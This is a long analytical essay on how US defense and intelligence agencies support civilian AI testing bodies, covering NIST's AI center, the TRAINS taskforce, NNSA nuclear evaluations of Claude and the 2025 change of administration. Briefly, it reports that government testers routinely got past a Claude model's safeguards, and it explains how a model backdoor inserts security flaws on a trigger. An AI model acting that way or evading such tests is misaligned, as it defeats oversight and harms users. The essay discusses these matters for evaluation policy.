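# National security agencies as patrons of civilian AI evaluation bodies

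## Who tests AI models for governments, and why security agencies care

Several governments now run civilian bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The US has a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither can license a model or forbid its release, so their findings have an effect only if people with power read them. Their testers can examine unreleased models because developers agree to give them access.

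Defense and intelligence agencies are among the most likely readers of AI evaluations. They want to know what the models can do, and they have knowledge about weapons and hacking that civilian testers lack. An agency acts as a patron when it provides a civilian body with money, staff, secret information or political protection because it wants the body's work. This support has obvious benefits for a weak civilian office and less obvious drawbacks. Most of the evidence on both comes from the US since 2024.

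### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it responds to harmful requests. In a typical cyber test, the testers build a mock company network on isolated machines, give the model a command line on one of them, and tell it to reach a protected file on another. They record how far it gets and how much computing and human help it uses.

Biology tests often measure people's performance as well as the model's. Researchers recruit volunteers with little laboratory training and randomly assign half to use the model and half to use ordinary web search. They then compare how many in each group can carry out a procedure on a harmless microbe that resembles work on a dangerous one. The gap between the groups is the model's "uplift". NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. These trials are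 slow, so the model may be out of date before the results are in.

A benchmark is a cheaper kind of test, a fixed set of questions that testers can put to any number of models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one in chemistry, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US center. Experts put together 600 questions on matters such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same method could make something useful or something dangerous. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. More worryingly, models that recognized a question as dual-use usually answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not track the balance of risk and benefit. Government testers collect this kind of evidence,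 but these are Scale's own figures, and correct answers on a chemistry test are far from showing that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

Governments test AI models that developers have already tested, partly because a company with a launch date has an interest in a reassuring result. Models also learn widely circulated tests, which inflates their scores. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale, told FedScoop that governments therefore need questions no model has seen. Scale builds such tests, but the point is a standard one. In a post on measurement science, NIST also complained that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. A public tester can at least put every model through the same procedure, and the center sought comments on a draft guide to doing so, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated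 Benchmark Evaluations*.

Secrecy also makes models harder to test, because a tester who does not know which step in building a weapon is the hard one cannot tell whether a model has explained it. Civilian testers run into this problem quickly, and only the security agencies can solve it for them.

### The US center and its legal position

NIST, a laboratory in the Commerce Department, has kept the national standards of measurement since 1901. In testimony to Congress, it has described itself as a "non-regulatory agency". The legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations."

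The AI center inside NIST has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would remain part of the agency. The current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came into use in autumn 2026, probably because President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), noted that the order does not change existing statutes or contracts and that the new term covers everything the old one did. The latest renaming therefore probably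 did not change the center's powers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little power. Transformer's mid-2026 assessment, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, found that no statute set out the center's responsibilities and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to it. Its funding for the year was about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund had spread over two years. Representative Jay Obernolte had announced a bill to write the center into law, MeriTalk reported, but had not yet introduced it. Until Congress passes such a law, the commerce secretary and the White House can rename the center, redirect it or tell it to keep quiet without a vote.

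The center has a mission statement and a set of agreements. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This leaves classified tests to others. The center also assesses foreign models, looks for hidden malicious behavior in them, and develops test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

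The agreements with developers are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and other large companies joined in 2026. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

### What the security agencies want from testing

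The center began working formally with many of these agencies in November 2024, through a taskforce on testing AI for national security (TRAINS). Their interests overlap less than the shared phrase "national security" suggests.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. A model that finds software flaws is relevant to both jobs. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on its deputy director's ambitions for a new voluntary testing program in which the NSA has a key role. The agency also runs the Super Intelligence Security Center, which it set up to detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems.

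By December 2026 the NSA's role had grown further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. One worry was encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it.

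VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test the top models by attacking them. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's description of the center as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Both could be roughly right. The center's few experts know language models very well, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's Fort Meade compound, some of them on code-breaking that no civilian office can match. If so, each has something the other needs, which gives the NSA a reason to support the center. The NSA would have much less reason to do so if VandeHei's stronger claim is right.

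The NSA is part of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), which is a customer for AI as well as a possible target. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, that will assess how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. This testing differs from biosecurity testing, which examines what a stranger could learn from a model, because a commander needs to know whether the model will leak secrets or follow instructions that an enemy has planted in a document.

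The Energy Department's weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain the country's nuclear arms, and they want to know whether a public model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Hardly anyone else can check, because US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A civilian without the right clearance could not write the hard questions or mark the answers. The department also has large supercomputers, and Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving the center into the department.

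The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of hospitals, banks and power lines. It mainly needs time, because its clients have to patch their systems before attackers get a model that can find the holes. But in April 2026, when Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access to it and CISA did not. Security agencies are therefore not always closer to the developers than civilian agencies are. That June, Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of designating models and gave CISA the job of helping rural hospitals, community banks and others get advanced defensive tools, according to the White House's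 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### What a patron can supply, and what to look for on the bill

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines why, between 1862 and 1928, officials at the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture got to shape policy while those at Interior mostly did not. Carpenter found that the successful officials had persuaded many different groups that they could do something nobody else could, which made them hard for politicians to overrule and hard for any single ally to control. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that agency heads often prize autonomy above a bigger budget, and advises them to be careful about joint ventures with other agencies. Carpenter's account suggests that a security agency is valuable to an evaluation body as one of several supporters, though Wilson's suggests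 that even then it may want to take over the body's work.

For a civilian evaluation body, there are four things such a friend might supply.

Money is the simplest form of patronage. A $5 million transfer from a defense account would raise the center's budget by a third. But the 2026 funding that Transformer lists came from Congress and a civilian technology fund, not from a security agency.

Security agencies usually share classified knowledge by lending cleared specialists who know which questions to ask. This support is probably the hardest to replace, because the center couldn't buy it even with a larger budget. Even choosing a topic can help: when Scale asked the government which security-related area to start with, it picked chemistry, which became the subject of DualChem.

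The center needs less help getting access to developers, because it has its own agreements with them. A patron can still improve its bargaining position, since a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon will be more reluctant to turn away testers the Pentagon has vouched for.

Political defense means that someone senior, with a stake in the center's results, objects when the White House or Congress tries to cut it, silence it or replace its leaders. This may matter more than funding to an office with no statutory basis. It also leaves the least evidence of any kind of support, because the important conversations are private.

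These benefits come with two possible drawbacks. The first is that the body may publish less. Classified tests produce classified results, and an agency that shares secrets will want a say in what the body publishes. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since nobody should publish the exact prompts that get a nerve agent recipe out of a chatbot. The harm comes from withholding findings that outsiders could have used safely. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

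The other drawback is that the body studies fewer kinds of risk. The center's stated focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers matches what security agencies need. Discrimination in hiring software and the effect of chatbots on children are not listed. The words "such as" allow for other risks, but a small staff will generally start with what its most important readers ask for.

### Telling patronage from security framing

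An evaluation body can have a narrow mission and a habit of secrecy without having a security agency as its patron. Politicians can describe its work as national security on their own initiative, while no security agency does anything to support it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of this security framing, which they called securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. That acceptance then permits measures that ordinary politics would not allow, including secrecy. A commerce secretary can securitize an issue through a press release, without any involvement from an intelligence agency.

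The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect civilian testing, because framing alone could bring both drawbacks and none of the support. If the center survived 2025 because it changed its vocabulary, its survival is not a reason to court the NSA. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave another explanation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, crediting lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. An advocacy group has some incentive to see things that way, but his explanation is close to what Carpenter's theory would predict.

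Several kinds of evidence would point to patronage:

- A security agency transfers money to the civilian body or lends it staff.
- The agency supplies test questions, or takes part in evaluations whose results it then uses.
- Its officials speak up for the body when someone threatens it, ideally at some cost to themselves and before the decision rather than after.
- The work that the agency relies on survives a round of cuts, while comparable work that it does not use disappears.

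Mission statements and speeches are much weaker evidence, because they would read the same if the security link were only framing. For example, NIST's list of departments with which the center must coordinate places a duty on the center but commits the Pentagon to nothing. Who leads a body also needs to be interpreted with caution. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the force's creation in October 2026, and according to VandeHei the president picked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton oversees the NSA, among other agencies. This may have given the center either a powerful ally or a powerful competitor.

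The public record also tends to show the drawbacks of patronage more clearly than its benefits. Anyone can count the reports a civilian body publishes and notice when they stop, but loans of cleared staff, shared classified tests and private advocacy at the White House may stay hidden for years. The absence of visible support is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

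## The 2024 US taskforce on testing AI for national security

On 24 October 2024 the White House published a National Security Memorandum on AI, in which President Biden told federal agencies how to use and test the technology. Biden had asked for the memorandum a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. One official on the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the US AI Safety Institute, the civilian center at NIST. Four weeks after the memorandum was published, the institute launched a taskforce, TRAINS, to carry it out.

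The charter was fragile because, as Shaw pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025), a president can revoke a predecessor's memorandum without asking Congress.

### How the memorandum divided the testing

Biden divided the work mainly by whether it was classified. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, and it would be the developers' main contact in government. Its tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and what a model might do without human direction. They would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate".

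The NSA would run classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive hacking, while a second agency would test for the same ability with public methods. The Energy Department, not the institute, would lead all testing for nuclear risk, including any unclassified tests. Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were further off, and the White House wanted a plan for those first.

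The deadlines ran from 120 to 270 days after the memorandum, which gives these dates:

| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of help with hacking | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to be able to run rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk | 21 February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Try to test at least two frontier models before release, and issue guidance to developers | 22 April 2025 |
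| Energy Department | Finish a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project for those tests | 21 July 2025 |
| The institute and the Energy Department | Report their findings to the president, separately | 21 July 2025 |

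Biden left office on 20 January 2025, a month before the earliest of these dates, so the next administration would decide whether to meet them. The press call took place thirteen days before the election, and neither the officials nor the reporters on it mentioned what a new administration might do.

The White House also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as the protection of classified information allowed. If an agency found that a model could do serious harm, the institute would tell the developer. This made the institute a go-between for the agencies, which held classified information, and the companies it worked with, which gave the NSA some reason to want the institute to exist.

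That reason was not very strong. Agencies kept the right to test any model they were thinking of buying, and the institute had no say over models for national security use. An agency with a large budget could therefore reach developers as a customer. (The 2026 executive order redrew this division.)

### Why a civilian body cannot test nuclear risk alone

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons secret automatically. Such information is "Restricted Data" until the government decides to release it, and lawyers call it "born secret".

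The rule can apply to people who have never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government invoked it against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication of the article for about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case. On a plain reading, the rule would also cover an accurate weapon design that a chatbot assembled from open textbooks, though no court has ruled on this.

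Suppose the institute had wanted to find out by itself whether a model could help someone build a bomb. It would have run into trouble at each stage:

1. The testers need good questions, and uncleared staff would have to guess which steps hold up real weapons programs.
2. They need somewhere safe to ask them. Anyone who types a classified question into a model on a company's servers has disclosed it to the company. The model has to run on a secure government system instead, so the developer must agree to let a copy of it leave the building.
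3. Someone has to mark the answers. Often only a weapons specialist can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and a specialist who tells an uncleared colleague "yes, that's right" has just confirmed a secret.
4. The results are sensitive too. A report that a model failed at one particular step tells the reader that the step is hard.
5. The developer then has to fix the problem, but its engineers are not cleared to hear exactly what the model should refuse to discuss.

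A civilian body with cleared staff and a secure room could do some of this, but it would still depend on the Energy Department to supply the questions, mark the answers and grant most of the clearances.

Hacking is easier for civilians to test, because much of the knowledge is public and an unclassified test on a mock network can measure a good deal. The NSA can add knowledge of unpublished security flaws and of what foreign hackers can already do, which helps in judging whether a model would give those hackers anything new.

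### The Energy Department's tests of Claude

The best-documented attempt to get round these problems began in April 2024, six months before the memorandum, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for purposes such as developing weapons. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) gave the first public account of the tests.

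The NNSA could not move its secrets to Anthropic, so its staff tested Anthropic's model, Claude, in a top secret environment. Anthropic, which worked with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before. By November 2024 the testers had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to last until February 2025.

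Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing.

According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. To share some of what it knew, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The company used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

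The NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier without sharing real examples, because the NNSA could not release classified material and Anthropic would not hand over its users' chats. They used artificial prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

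In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. It classified the other 5.2% as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) initially reported that figure backwards, then corrected it.

The absence of false alarms doesn't rule out a rate high enough to matter in practice. Taken together, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4% (at 95% confidence). People ask about reactors and nuclear news far more often than they plan bombs, so even a 1% rate could mean that most flagged conversations were innocent.

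The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East led users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A further step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also flagged some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

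The public therefore knows that the tests took place, how the partners built the classifier and how it scored, but not how much help Claude could have given a bomb-maker, which was the original question. Even a one-line verdict would be awkward to publish. If the NNSA announced each model that it found harmless, its silence about another model would suggest to bomb-makers that the model could help them. Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group releases such material only after experts have reviewed it.

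Neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions the AI Safety Institute having any role in this work. The NNSA dealt directly with a developer, without a civilian intermediary. The episode is good evidence that testing AI for nuclear risks requires a security agency. It is also some evidence that a security agency with a monopoly on the relevant knowledge does not need a civilian body, and so has little reason to be its patron.

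### Who joined TRAINS, and what they promised

On 20 November 2024 the institute brought several of these agencies together under its own chairmanship. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
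- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The Department of Energy (2024) named the laboratories in its own copy of the announcement. They included the three weapons laboratories and Lawrence Berkeley, which mostly does open science. The health institutes also took part, so not all of the taskforce's members were security agencies.

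NIST's list of subjects for the taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Biden's memorandum had not asked the institute to test for conventional military uses. Including nuclear security also gave the institute a part in discussions of nuclear risk, although the memorandum barred it from leading those assessments. The list omits privacy and discrimination, which the memorandum included.

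The taskforce added a security program to the institute, which kept up its other work in 2024. MeriTalk reported that in the same week the institute published its first guidance on synthetic content, dealing with AI-generated child abuse images, impersonation and fraud.

Each member of the taskforce promised expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. Together they would develop benchmarks and other test methods, assess risks and try to break models' safeguards. NIST did not state a budget or staff numbers.

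One member, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL 2024), described what joining involved. It sent two representatives, Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who also led a committee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who ran the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to let experts evaluate models before deployment. Both had other jobs, so the laboratory seems to have contributed some of their time rather than lending full-time staff. Other members may have given more.

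The taskforce, TRAINS, outlasted the administration that created it. In a note added to the announcement, NIST wrote that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI, as the center was renamed in 2025, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The original headline listed six: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. (The NSA is part of Defense, so a stricter count would be five.) NIST did not identify the additional agencies.

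This growth is modest evidence that agencies found the meetings worth attending, since they had no need to keep up a Biden-era committee for appearances after January 2025. But joining a committee takes little effort, and a busy agency may join just to find out what the others are doing.

### What the taskforce is known to have produced

TRAINS has published no known evaluation, benchmark or risk assessment under its own name. The center's reports may include some of the taskforce's work, but NIST's announcement doesn't point to any, even after its 2026 update.

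A 2026 newsletter article, *US to evaluate upcoming models*, reported that TRAINS would assess the models that leading companies had agreed to submit before release. It described the taskforce as new about eighteen months after its launch, which suggests that the public had heard little from it. The article did not report any test results.

The institute could publish its findings when it worked in the open. In the week the taskforce launched, the institute and its British counterpart released early findings on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic released it. TIME reported that both institutes found that people could "routinely" get round the model's safeguards. This work predated TRAINS, so it was not the taskforce's, but it shows that a civilian body could tell the public about a model's weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them.

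The silence since has several possible explanations. The members may have done a lot of classified work. They may have supplied questions and advice for evaluations that the center published under its own name. Or they may have met and exchanged information but done little joint testing. The public record doesn't show which is closest to the truth, and it became harder to interpret in June 2026, when the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Transformer wrote that summer that the center's duties "theoretically" included coordinating federal agencies on AI risks.

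TRAINS is therefore only weak evidence of patronage. The agencies joined and promised relevant support, but nobody has documented that the institute received money, staff on long-term loan or classified questions through the taskforce.

### Did the institute build TRAINS to gain allies?

Donald Trump, whose platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, won the presidency on 5 November 2024. The institute owed much of its standing to that order. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) reported that Trump had not said what he would do about the institute, and that his transition team did not answer the reporters' questions. Fifteen days after the election, the institute announced that it was leading a group that included the Pentagon, the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its leaders may have wanted partners whom a Republican president would hesitate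 to offend.

The memorandum's section on testing told the agencies to coordinate but did not mention a taskforce, so someone chose to create a standing body with a name, a membership list and a press release. The law firm Hunton, in *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, placed the taskforce's launch among the measures agencies were taking quickly before the change of administration.

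The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. The announcement came on the opening day of the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, and officials had announced the date of that meeting in September, before the election. The White House had been preparing the memorandum for a year. The NSA and the Energy Department had until February to build testing programs in coordination with the institute, so they needed some kind of joint group soon, whoever was president.

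The participants' public statements fit either story. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called safe AI "a public safety and national security imperative" in the announcement, and told the San Francisco meeting the same day that "this room is bigger than politics". In December, Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, was asked what the next administration should keep. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" and argued that the institute's work should appeal to both parties because it was voluntary. He added that companies were grateful for help on biology from experts in the Energy and Defense departments.

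These officials were plainly thinking about whether the institute would survive, but no participant is known to have said that they created TRAINS to protect it. That motive is an inference from the timing. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* mentioned both the launch and the doubts about the institute's future, but did not suggest that one had caused the other.

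If the taskforce was meant to protect the institute, the institute's defenders made little use of it in the months that followed. Shaw predicted in January 2025 that the memorandum's testing provisions might survive because they put no obligations on companies and dealt with national security. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued for keeping the institute and giving it more money because the government needs to understand catastrophic risks, and because the institute had excellent technical staff and no power to regulate. Ball did not mention TRAINS or the wishes of the NSA. Industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already pressing Congress to write the institute into law before the taskforce existed.

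The memorandum is enough to explain why the agencies had to work together, and the San Francisco meeting is enough to explain the date. The institute's leaders probably also saw the Pentagon as a useful ally, since their office was under threat, but this probably affected, at most, how prominently the institute advertised the arrangement.

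## How the US institute survived the change of administration in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had created the US AI Safety Institute in response to that order, but the repeal did not itself abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

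The repeal left the institute vulnerable. It still had staff and testing agreements with two developers, but the commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. Its survival therefore depended mostly on Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, and on whoever could influence him.

### January to March: a threatened cut and a smaller one

At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Lutnick called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted to set AI standards with the same light touch that NIST had used in cybersecurity. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, then asked in writing whether he would support NIST's work on AI standards and on testing for reliability and safety. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Lutnick replied that NIST should ensure American leadership on standards,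 and he promised to work on legislation with Cantwell and two Republicans, Todd Young and Ted Cruz, but he did not mention testing or safety.

On 4 February, Axios (2025) reported that a group of advocates of safe AI had written to Senate leaders in support of Lutnick, citing his views on NIST standards and on export controls.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) said her departure left open the institute's direction under Trump. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head. The administration left the institute's staff out of that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation.

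On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees. Such employees have typically been in a federal job for less than a year and are easier to fire. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Axios described the institute as "gutted", though NIST had not yet fired anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice but that officials had not decided how many to dismiss.

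The actual cut, on 3 March, was about a seventh of that size. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked on semiconductor subsidies, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. The people who tested models therefore seem to have kept their jobs.

The exemption apparently covered technical staff throughout NIST, including people who had nothing to do with AI or weapons, so the institute's security work probably doesn't explain it. The courts may also have played a part. Around the same time, a federal judge told the government's personnel office to withdraw its directive to fire probationary employees. The National Science Foundation then took back about half of the 170 people it had dismissed, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

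### The rewritten research agreements

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that help with its AI research. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, which is separate from the agreements that let the government test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had sent members a new version. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The new version also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing its origin, a subject on which the institute had published guidance four months earlier.

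In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) described President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI as beginning to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. NIST had long guarded its reputation for being apolitical, and Whitford asked how Republican priorities might affect the way it studied AI.

The institute's mission began to narrow three months before its name changed, under pressure from the White House. There is no sign that the NSA or the Pentagon asked NIST to stop working on fairness.

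### Comparing the old and new missions

Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center six tasks. The table compares these tasks with Biden's October 2024 memorandum and with Tech Policy Press's summary of the institute's founding aims.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
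|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with developers | Main contact in government, through voluntary agreements | "Primary point of contact", through voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Lead unclassified tests | Lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Work with security agencies | Coordinate tests with them | Coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
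| Test methods | Develop standard metrics and advance the science of testing | Develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with more stress on security |
| Foreign models | Not a listed task | Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Added |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | Not a listed task | Look for covert malicious behavior in adversaries' systems | Added |
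| Other governments | Work with partners abroad on reducing risk | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by them, and help ensure US dominance of standards | Reversed |
| Models acting without human direction | Test for it | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Test "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| The word "safety" | In the name and the founding aims | Absent | Dropped |

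A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A model might write sound code for most users, for example, but insert a security flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the testers would not know which input to try.

In explaining the changes, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that the center would keep commercial AI secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. A secretary who was keeping the institute as a favor to the intelligence agencies is unlikely to have begun by accusing people of using national security as a pretext.

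Transformer's sources said in 2026 that the center had kept testing frontier models as it had under Biden. It even had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. Tech Policy Press had interpreted the new mission as a move toward accelerationism, which would put innovation, speed and global competition before everything else. That was a fair reading of the statement, but it did not match what the testers did next.

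The agreements with developers also survived, in renegotiated form. The 2024 versions were to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The renegotiated versions reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios did not report which terms had changed, but the arrangement still included testing before and after release.

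The institute's work on wider social harms fared worse. Privacy and discrimination were never the core of its testing, but between the March agreement and the June statement they disappeared from its research program and its mission.

### New tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Much of what it asked of the center appears in the copy of the text kept by the policy database AGORA, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025):

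- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
- work with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the White House to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- join a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how models work inside, keeping them under control and making them harder to trick
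- help run a hackathon with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems
- help write guidelines that other federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations
- bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

The plan also called on the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to help cyberattack response teams prepare for incidents involving AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier risks because it acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers. The law firm Steptoe thought the center's findings might lead to regulations if they exposed risks that existing regulators had the power to address.

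Two of these tasks could have brought the center real support from security agencies. One is the intelligence work, because a civilian office that helps decide what to collect on Chinese AI has a good argument for seeing the results. The other is the DARPA program. Its three subjects are close to the core of technical AI safety research, so the plan restored some of what the June statement had left out, presented as work to make AI reliable enough for defense.

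But the plan consisted of recommendations and came with no money, and there is no public record that DARPA paid for any of the center's work.

The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. This narrowed NIST's work as a whole, including parts with no security role.

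### Did security work save the institute?

There is some evidence that support from security agencies helped the institute survive. The tasks that survived with the least change, testing whether AI models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, are the ones those agencies have most reason to want. The interagency taskforce, TRAINS, also continued after the institute was renamed.

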